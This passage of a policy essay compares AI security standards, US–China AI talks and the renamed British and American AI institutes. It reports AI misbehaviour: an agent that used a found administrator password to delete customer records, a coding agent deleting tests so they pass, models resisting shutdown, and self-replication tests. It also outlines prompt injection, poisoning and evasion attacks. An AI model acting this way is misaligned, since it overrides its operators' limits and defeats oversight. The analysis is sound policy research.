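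A company that met every requirement would have restricted the agent's access, logged its actions and prepared incident and recovery plans. The deletion would have been less likely, and easier to reconstruct afterwards. But the company could have complied without anyone watching during the deletion and without a stop button for the agent. This supports the vehicle thesis only for harm that depends on access.

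The standard barely addresses harm that needs no extra access. The biased hiring tool described earlier could satisfy all 49 "shall" provisions. The nearest relevant duty, in 5.3.1-2.1, is to tell end-users about a system's limitations and potential failure modes, but here the end-user is the employer. The standard never uses the word "misalignment" and mentions "alignment" only once, in its definition of guardrails. Only one provision mentions guardrails, and it recommends that developers document them.

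### What third parties are owed

Operators must tell customers who use an AI system how their data will be used and stored, give them guidance on appropriate use and announce model updates in advance. The only provision for people outside that relationship is a recommendation, 5.3.1-3, that developers and operators "should" support affected entities, as well as end-users, during and after a cyber security incident.

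Even this provision is hard to rely on, because it suggests settling the process in contracts with end-users, which a third party wouldn't have signed. The standard also doesn't define "cyber security incident", so a company could argue that its own agent's mistake wasn't one.

The definition of "affected entities" is also a problem. DSIT created the category after respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out consumers and technologies that AI systems affect. Yet the definition covers individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, it excludes a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects, because the decision affects her directly. She isn't an end-user either, since the employer uses the tool. This looks like a drafting error, but it appears in both the code and the European Standard.

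### Companion documents and adoption

Many respondents asked for more detail. Only 45% of those who answered the question thought the draft had enough, though DSIT called this a majority in its response. DSIT declined to add more sub-provisions and commissioned an implementation guide instead. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) names John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, as the guide's author. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each version.

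ETSI published its version of the guide, TR 104 128, in May 2025 under the same series title as the standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). The guide is a technical report, and a company can conform to EN 304 223 without following it. This affects the safety content because DSIT moved some material from the draft code into the guide. The draft had quoted NCSC advice to consider, when choosing a model, how well one can "align, interpret and explain" its outputs. That advice was already optional in the draft, and it is now in a separate document from the requirements.

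TS 104 216, which is meant to explain how to assess whether a system conforms to EN 304 223, may matter more. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK, described it as still in development in January 2026. Its drafters will have to give assessors a way to check 5.1.2-2. A test that only simulates attacks and outages would give "system failure" its narrow meaning. If the test also looked for unauthorised actions by the system itself, it would bring a safety requirement into the security standard without changing the standard's wording.

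ETSI's planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, would go further into societal harm by covering deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation. ETSI (2026) describes it as applying the standard's principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. It would be the clearest case so far of a security committee addressing harm to the public. It would overlap only partly with safety, because deepfakes and disinformation usually involve an intent to deceive. Of the announced topics, only misinformation would include a chatbot that misleads people through its own errors.

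National standards bodies had little choice about adopting the standard. ETSI gave them until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), an entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue that lists no related EU directive or regulation. Slovenia followed on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

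In January 2026 techUK reported that DSIT was trying to raise awareness of the standard and broaden its adoption, and that the British code would soon change to match it. Cost may slow adoption, since 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a consultation question about it expected financial or other effects from meeting the requirements.

Before the consultation, DSIT commissioned a survey of 350 British businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specific to AI, and 39% had no particular security requirements that they expected AI companies to build into their products. Repeating those two questions would be a better test of the standard than counting the countries that have published it.

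## ISO/IEC 27090 and whether rival states agree faster on security

EN 304 223 went from a British consultation to adoption in under 19 months, but European standards bodies voted on it, and most of their governments are allies. The United States and China both have voting members on SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security. ISO/IEC 27090, the subcommittee's AI security standard, is therefore a better test of whether rival states agree on security sooner than on safety, which would support the vehicle thesis.

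### Drafting and publication

SC 27's working group on security controls started the standard in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide by IsecT, a company that follows the subcommittee's work. National bodies released a full draft for comment in April 2025, and the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, gives 9 July as the end of the public enquiry (*ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, 2025). Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records that ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 (*ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*, 2026) and published the standard on 14 October (*ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026).

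The drafters narrowed the scope before publication. The 2025 draft's scope, as given in ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025), covers "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the published scope covers "security threats and compromises". A system can fail without being attacked, whereas a compromise normally implies that somebody broke in. DSIT, by contrast, had added "AI system failure" to the things a system must withstand. The SC 27 drafters may only have wanted the scope to match the contents, since the title of their 2025 draft already mentioned only threats.

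The title of ISO/IEC 27090 no longer includes the word "guidance", and according to its published scope statement, the document aims to provide information. A company can use the standard to plan its defences, but it contains little that a company could be certified against.

### The attacks it describes

IsecT counts at least a dozen types of attack in the standard. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, what it could do to an organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. Most of them could affect, for example, a bank that uses a model to flag fraudulent payments.

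Poisoning corrupts what the model learns. A fraudster who can slip records into the bank's training data labels stolen payments as genuine, and the model learns to let similar payments through. In an evasion attack, he leaves the model alone and changes what he sends it. If $f$ is the model and $x$ is a payment that it flags, he looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x) = \text{fraud} \quad \text{but} \quad f(x+\delta) = \text{genuine},$$

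while the altered payment still moves the money. He might change the time, the amount or the description until one version gets through.

Inference attacks target the training data. In membership inference, an outsider tries to learn whether the bank trained the model on a particular person's records. Models often give more confident answers about records they have seen before, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs details of the training data from the model's answers.

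A thief can steal the model by copying its files. He can also send it thousands of invented payments, record its outputs and train an imitation on them, without breaking into the bank's network.

Prompt injection requires a model that takes instructions in ordinary language. Suppose the bank also has an assistant that reads customers' emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten account statements. The assistant may comply, because it receives the bank's instructions and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In output injection, the attacker gets the assistant to write a command, which another program then runs without checking it.

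Defences can interfere with one another, and the standard has a clause on how mitigations interact. For example, training the fraud model to resist evasion can make membership inference easier. One annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets they damage. Another covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data.

### What it leaves out

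IsecT mainly criticises the standard for dealing with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries while largely disregarding design flaws, bugs and power failures. It also says the standard neglects insiders and focuses on threats that concern a system's owner, at the expense of its users and third parties. The scope excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems.

In an earlier post, *AI security standard 27090*, IsecT made similar complaints about the final draft. It noted that the draft didn't specifically cover a set of severe AI risks that more than 200 experts had assessed for an MIT study. It also partly excused the drafters, who had started in 2022 and were using a process that takes three years or more to standardise a field that changes daily.

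Most of this describes the scope fairly, although a narrow scope isn't necessarily a fault in a security standard. The complaint about insiders seems weaker, because an employee who poisons the training data does much the same thing as an outsider, and checks on the data could catch either. Third parties also benefit indirectly, since the bank's customers are better off if its assistant ignores the malicious email.

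ISO/IEC 27090 is mainly about attacks on AI systems, and nobody attacked the agent that found an administrator's password and deleted customer records. The standard does have a clause on applying ordinary information security, and keeping passwords out of old files would have stopped the agent. But the European standard, EN 304 223, also requires limits on an AI system's permissions, so ISO/IEC 27090 seems less useful for safety. It does no more than EN 304 223 about the biased hiring tool.

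### Why rivals might agree faster on security

A security standard can describe an attack without identifying the attacker. Someone who poisons a bank's data could be a criminal, a competitor or a foreign intelligence officer, so American and Chinese delegates can approve the same text even if each side pictures the other as the attacker. A standard on harmful content is harder to keep vague, because someone has to decide which content is harmful.

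Security experts also start with more in common. They have long used the same terms, such as confidentiality and integrity, and SC 27 already had a large family of information security standards. Some also work on several texts at once. In *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, van der Veer (2024), a consultant, lists work on both ISO/IEC 27090 and the cyber security requirements for the EU's AI Act. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) reported that volunteers at OWASP, a software security organisation, had contributed their AI security framework to both.

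This advantage is smaller than it looks. IsecT notes that ISO/IEC 27090 draws on four other standards, covering AI terminology, the AI life cycle, AI management and AI governance. All four came from SC 42, the AI subcommittee that also handles safety. National delegations had therefore already agreed on a common AI vocabulary in the committee where, according to this argument, agreement should be harder.

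Commercial interests probably help the two countries agree on security too. AI companies in both lose money when somebody steals a model, and exporters would rather meet one international standard than several national ones. Companies have less incentive to support standards on bias, because the job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool aren't its buyers. But a company may also want a strict rule that keeps a foreign competitor out of its home market, and it can use security to justify one.

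Security controls are often easier to test than safety properties. An auditor can try to log in to a server without permission, but there is no accepted test for whether a model has aims its developers didn't intend. This advantage applies more to ordinary controls than to defenses against attacks specific to AI. Laboratories evaluate security products against ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria. In March 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) recommended that editors prepare a first working draft on extending those criteria to AI functions. So international tests for AI security were still at an early stage when ISO/IEC 27090 was nearly finished.

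Governments disagree less about protecting models from theft than about fairness or acceptable speech. Guo and Zhang's finding that "safety" is associated with health in EU documents and with stability in Chinese ones is consistent with this. But governments also disagree about values in security. For example, those that want access to their citizens' encrypted messages view confidentiality differently from those that don't.

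### Comparing the time taken

ISO/IEC 27090 appears to have taken longer than comparable safety work at ISO and IEC, though it should have taken less time if these reasons were strong. IsecT gives only the year work began, 2022, so the standard took between 46 months, if work began in December, and 57 months, if it began in January. The three SC 42 documents timed earlier took about 36 to 45 months, including about 38 for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

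ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest match because it is also a full international standard and had to pass the same kind of votes. It contains requirements, which delegates usually argue over more than advice. The start dates may not be comparable, since IsecT's could include preliminary work that the SC 42 figures leave out. The spread of chatbots from late 2022 may also have given the security drafters extra work. These four documents give no sign that security standards are agreed faster, though four are too few to show that they are slower.

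Publication also doesn't prove that rivals agreed, because a standard can be published even if the United States or China votes against it. An ISO/IEC draft generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Only the country-by-country ballots would show whether both countries supported ISO/IEC 27090.

### Simon and Speck

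SC 27 has also rejected security proposals because its members distrusted whoever made them. In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, such as sensors, that lack the computing power for heavier encryption. The American side later proposed them for an SC 27 standard on lightweight cryptography.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had placed a back door in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator already in an ISO standard. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the agency was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The NSA dropped the weaker versions, but SC 27 rejected the rest in April 2018, although nobody had published an attack that broke the full ciphers.

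This weakens two of the proposed reasons for faster agreement. A common attacker no longer helps states agree once delegates suspect that the attacker is one of the participating states. Testing didn't settle the matter either, because researchers can show that known attacks fail but can't rule out a secret one held by the NSA. The countries that Reuters named are also American allies, so an alliance didn't guarantee trust.

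The case is less relevant to ISO/IEC 27090 because delegates must trust a specific design to adopt a cipher, but can judge advice on data poisoning for themselves, whoever wrote it. Such distrust would matter more if a future standard required a particular country's monitoring software or test suite. It can also vary between committees. Later in 2018, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for identification technology included both ciphers in its standards for radio tags.

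### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety is the best-known counterexample to the claim that rival states agree faster on security. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government had announced less than five months earlier, in June. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and refers to problems of control and of alignment with human intent.

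The British and American guidelines for secure AI development came out later that month, and China was not among the 18 countries whose agencies endorsed them. The safety declaration had more signatories, including both China and the United States. The comparison is imperfect because China may not have been invited to endorse the guidelines. The guidelines also give developers technical advice, which the declaration does not.

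States don't always agree on broad statements about AI. The Paris summit declaration of February 2025, on inclusive and sustainable AI, divided Western allies: France and Germany signed it, as did China, while the United States and Britain refused.

### Allies, rivals and binding texts

The subject of a text may matter less than who has to agree to it and what it obliges them to do. Two treaties help separate these factors. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law binds the states that ratify it, and its first signatories in 2024 included the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. The UN convention against cybercrime began with a Russian-sponsored resolution in 2019, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024.

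| Text | Main subject | Who agreed | Approximate time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Safety | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Under 5 months | Political statement |
| EN 304 223 | Security | European standards bodies | Under 19 months | Voluntary requirements |
| Council of Europe convention | Rights and democracy | Mostly allies | 2 years of negotiation | Binding once ratified |
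| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management | ISO and IEC members, by vote | 38 months | Voluntary requirements |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security | ISO and IEC members, by vote | 46–57 months | Voluntary guidance |
| UN cybercrime convention | Security | UN members, without a vote | 5 years | Binding once ratified |

The three security texts range from second fastest to slowest, so membership seems to explain speed better than subject does. The two texts that mainly needed agreement among allies took about two years or less, and of the four that also involved rivals, only the one without specific duties was quicker. Allies agreed on a binding treaty on rights, where values should matter most, in less than half the time the whole UN needed for one on cybercrime.

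Six well-known texts, which vary in length and difficulty, are too few to be confident about whether rival states agree faster on security. The UN cybercrime treaty shows that rivals can eventually agree on binding security rules. But the United States didn't sign it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, so agreement on the wording didn't settle which states would be bound by it.

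### US–China talks before 2026

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing are a narrower test because no allies are involved. Discussion of safety went badly at first. When the two governments met in Switzerland in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes this account to four people who attended.

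The delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Even so, the two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a commitment about human control rather than cybersecurity.

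Official dialogue then stopped for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The *Los Angeles Times* reported that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, revived the idea of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026. This is the best evidence that security brings rivals together, because a cyber threat restarted a conversation that concern about runaway AI had not sustained.

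Safety concerns also contributed. ThePrint quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who said before the September talks that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

### The dialogue and incident channel

Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round of the new dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that it took place within the two countries' existing mechanism for trade consultations. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

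ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council called it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the American term. More importantly, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

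Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally hacking a hospital and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

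The developer in Triolo's example would see misbehaviour without an attacker, while the victim would see a break-in. A channel that covered such a case would address a safety failure because another country experiences it as a security incident, much as the vehicle thesis predicts. But the channel would only cover harm that crosses a border and looks like an attack, so neither government would have reason to use it for problems with a hiring tool.

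The United States appeared to want a broader agenda for the November round. Bessent wanted the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary listed neither. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two sides planned to share testing methods, which would be the closest the dialogue has come to work on standards.

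Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention the incident channel. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

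The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two countries also continued to compete. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met.

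Two months after the September summit, the public results were one round of talks, an agreement to set up a channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI. On 17 November EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The results so far fit the earlier argument in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that endorsement by leaders, without agencies to evaluate models and set thresholds, produces "a channel rather than a process".

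The two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Some of the work the channel needs must happen within each country, however. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need its own system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government might not learn that an agent from one of its own companies had broken into a foreign network until the other government called.

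## The British and American AI safety institutes after their renaming

Around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to study and test the most advanced models. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

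The renamings are a more direct test of the crowding-out thesis than a count of published standards, because the same organisations existed before and after. If the thesis is right, projects on bias, loss of control and social harm should have lost money or staff, or ended, when ministers shifted their focus to security.

### What the ministers said

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would build closer ties with defence scientists and the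 NCSC. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Yet Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are consistent with the exclusion of bias only if the institute had done little work on bias before. If so, Britain mainly gave up a commitment to work on bias rather than an active programme.

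Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would instead deal with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and responsible to use). DSIT's response on the code of practice had mentioned a grant competition, apparently this Challenge, that had awarded a little over £465,000.

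Kyle also told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that Britain must not ignore them. Kyle, who put "security" in the institute's name, thus kept misalignment in its remit but removed bias, which is a much better documented problem than misalignment.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave quite different reasons on 3 June. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government. It would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess rivals' AI systems and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome. Lutnick named no subjects that CAISI would drop, but the word "demonstrable"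 suggested less interest in harms that were still mostly predictions.

Securitization describes the British renaming better than the American one, because Lutnick criticized the use of security as a pretext for regulation and chose a name that refers to standards and innovation. If American safety work shrank afterwards, the cause could be hostility to regulation rather than competition from security work.

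Days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios reported. A bipartisan bill to create a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability had cleared a congressional committee in 2024, so some American lawmakers already wanted a different name before President Trump returned to office.

### What the critics objected to

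UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who welcomed fast action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's scope. He said the government had earlier promised that the institute would tackle a wider range of harms to people and society. He also wanted somebody to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

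Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, welcomed the prospect of research into the weaknesses of models that armed forces might use. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to those models being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships. The British announcement gave some grounds for her concern, since it included a new agreement with Anthropic, which also works with the British institute on evaluating models. On her account, the institute could become less useful for safety even if it kept all its projects.

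Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* reports that the British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and dropped references to "unequal outcomes". In the United States, NIST told scientists who worked with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Rachovitsa also reports that the two governments proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, that the network rejected the proposal at the time, and that the United States did not take part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises.

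Her conclusion that both bodies now focus only on security risks goes too far, because Kyle's letter and some of the later work contradict it. Changes of wording are also hard to interpret, since a new label can hide a cut to a project or protect the project from one. The testing exercises that the American body missed are firmer evidence, because they show it taking part in less shared work.

Commentators also disagreed about the American change. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Both wrote soon after the announcement, before CAISI had much of a record.

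### Money and research in Britain

The British government announced another £120 million for its renamed institute on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It had launched the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, with £100 million in 2023.

The award was part of a larger security package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the total for AI security at more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that tracks software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". An agent can go rogue without an attacker, so the unit may well spend much of its time on misbehaviour rather than attacks.

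The institute continued its earlier research on whether models can act autonomously and evade oversight, whereas the crowding-out thesis implies that work on loss of control would have suffered. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, its researchers published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute has since tested whether agents take actions that nobody asked for.

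In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This research counts as safety work under the definition used here, although the institute that funds it now has "security" in its name.

Some research on society also continued. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues at the institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The study is evidence against Rachovitsa's expectation that the institute's new research agenda would leave little room for work on human influence.

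Research on persuasion is easy to present as security work because a hostile government could use a persuasive model for propaganda, though it is also useful to people worried about a company manipulating its own customers. Bias in a hiring tool benefits no foreign adversary, and the institute gave up its research on bias. Under the security label, the institute seems to have kept the societal research that also applies to threats from adversaries.

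The government still funds research on AI and jobs, but outside the security institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape work, and techUK lists another £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. The available figures suggest that research on bias has fared worse. The security institute's new award is more than 250 times the sum that DSIT reported for its fairness grants. The two amounts cover different periods, and departments may fund other work on bias, but these factors can't easily explain such a large gap.

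This partly supports the crowding-out thesis. Ministers excluded bias in the same announcement that gave the institute its security focus, a closer link than anything in the consultation on the code of practice. But this doesn't show that the demands of security work caused the exclusion. Ministers might have dropped bias to avoid a quarrel with Washington over "ideological" AI, whatever the institute was called.

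The AI Security Institute has also changed departments and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Its stated mission, which would suit either its old or new name, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

### The stalled American guidance on misuse

The main documents from the American institute show a less steady course.

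| Document | Date | Status | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) | January 2025 | Still a draft in January 2026 | Concerns people who misuse models |
| Request for information on agents | January 2026 | Closed to comments in March 2026 | Included where it threatens security |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme of work | Not named in its three aims |
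| Practices for AI incidents | October 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Main subject |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute issued the second public draft of its guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in the last weeks of the Biden administration, before it was renamed CAISI. "Dual-use" models can do both beneficial and dangerous work, such as designing drugs and designing poisons. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the public could comment on the draft's voluntary practices until 15 March 2025. Almost ten months later, CAISI still cited the document as a second draft.

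This draft seems to have stalled because the administration didn't want to publish advice that told developers how to restrain their models. Security work probably didn't displace it, since the draft dealt with dangers such as the use of AI agents for cyber-attacks, and Lutnick had put cybersecurity at the top of CAISI's list of risks. In July 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that NIST should move from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements, and that he expected it to standardise evaluations later, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The draft may have had to wait for the same reason, although NIST could also have found the comments hard to reconcile.

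### The request for information on agents

The American institute's staff had already published research in January 2025, under its old name, on how attackers can hijack agents. On 8 January 2026 CAISI asked outsiders for advice in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A request for information invites comments that an agency may use in later guidance, and it imposes no duties. CAISI concentrated on three risks that arise from the machine-learning model inside an agent:

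- An attacker can give the model hostile data, either during training or while it is working.
- Somebody can plant a backdoor in the model on purpose.
- The behaviour of "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity".

For the last of these, CAISI gave the example of models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests does this if it deletes the tests.

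The request therefore covers misaligned models with no attacker present. The accompanying press release, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, states that models may take actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". This idea of security is broader than Lin and colleagues' and closer to the 1991 definition in *Computers at Risk*. The request would cover the agent that found an administrator's password and deleted customer records, because it damaged the integrity and availability of the data.

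However, CAISI included misaligned behaviour only if it threatens one of the three security properties and the system can make lasting changes outside itself. An agent that sent customers false information from its own email account would probably be out of scope, since it would not expose, alter or block protected data. CAISI also said it didn't want general comments on chatbots, which excludes a chatbot that misled its users. The biased hiring tool would also be out of scope, unless someone could show that its rankings threatened the security of an agent system.

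Within those limits, CAISI asked about several things that EN 304 223 only recommends or leaves out. It asked how people could approve an agent's important actions, how operators could restrict its environment and how they could undo unwanted actions. It also asked how to manage an agent's dealings with people who aren't using it, a group that the European Standard barely protects. CAISI told respondents who were short of time to prioritise nine of its 24 main questions, including the one on undoing actions but not the one on people who aren't using the agent.

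The statute that CAISI cited as authority for the request also uses the word "safety". It allows NIST to develop best practices for AI systems, "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks". Lutnick's renaming of the institute did not change the statute, which only Congress can amend.

### How people answered

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, responded to the request in a way largely consistent with the vehicle thesis. It used CAISI's own headings and cited experiments by Palisade Research on models that resist being shut down. It argued that solving such problems would make businesses and the public more willing to adopt agents. A group mainly concerned with safety could thus raise loss of control in a security consultation, in terms that appeal to an administration keen on adoption.

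The Technology Policy Institute (2026), which summarised the responses, found that the most common position was more modest: to extend existing frameworks with sections for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among the supporters. This would put agent rules in documents that many organisations already use. But existing security catalogues are better suited to restricting an agent's access than to establishing what a model is trying to do, so they might address only some safety concerns.

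NIST published its own account in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption and that established cybersecurity practices need to change. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The abstract doesn't mention misaligned objectives, so the subject may have mattered less to respondents than to the officials who wrote the request.

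NIST already had two projects to extend its security frameworks to AI. *NIST wants your help to secure AI agents* (Monsanto, 2026) mentions a 2025 concept paper on applying the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy measures, to AI systems. Each adaptation, which NIST calls an "overlay", selects and adjusts controls for a particular use. The other project is a profile that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these meets the definition of an AI security standard. The profile reached the preliminary draft stage in December 2025. The final versions of both the overlays and the profile would be voluntary.

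### From the agent initiative to rules for incidents

On 17 February 2026, while the request was still open, CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, to encourage open-source protocols that let agents work together, and to fund or conduct research on agent security and identity. Identity here means establishing which agent is acting and what it may do.

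The initiative's purpose was partly strategic. NIST promised to help with "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) interpreted the initiative as a response to China. None of its three aims mentions misaligned objectives, although the January request, through which NIST invited people to contribute, does mention them. Work on identity could help with misbehaviour by linking each action to a particular agent, but it would be less help in deciding whether the agent should have taken that action.

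CAISI went much further in October 2026, when it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and CISA for incidents during the training or evaluation of advanced models. By then it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices address agents that, without instruction, undermine their operators' rules or human oversight. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

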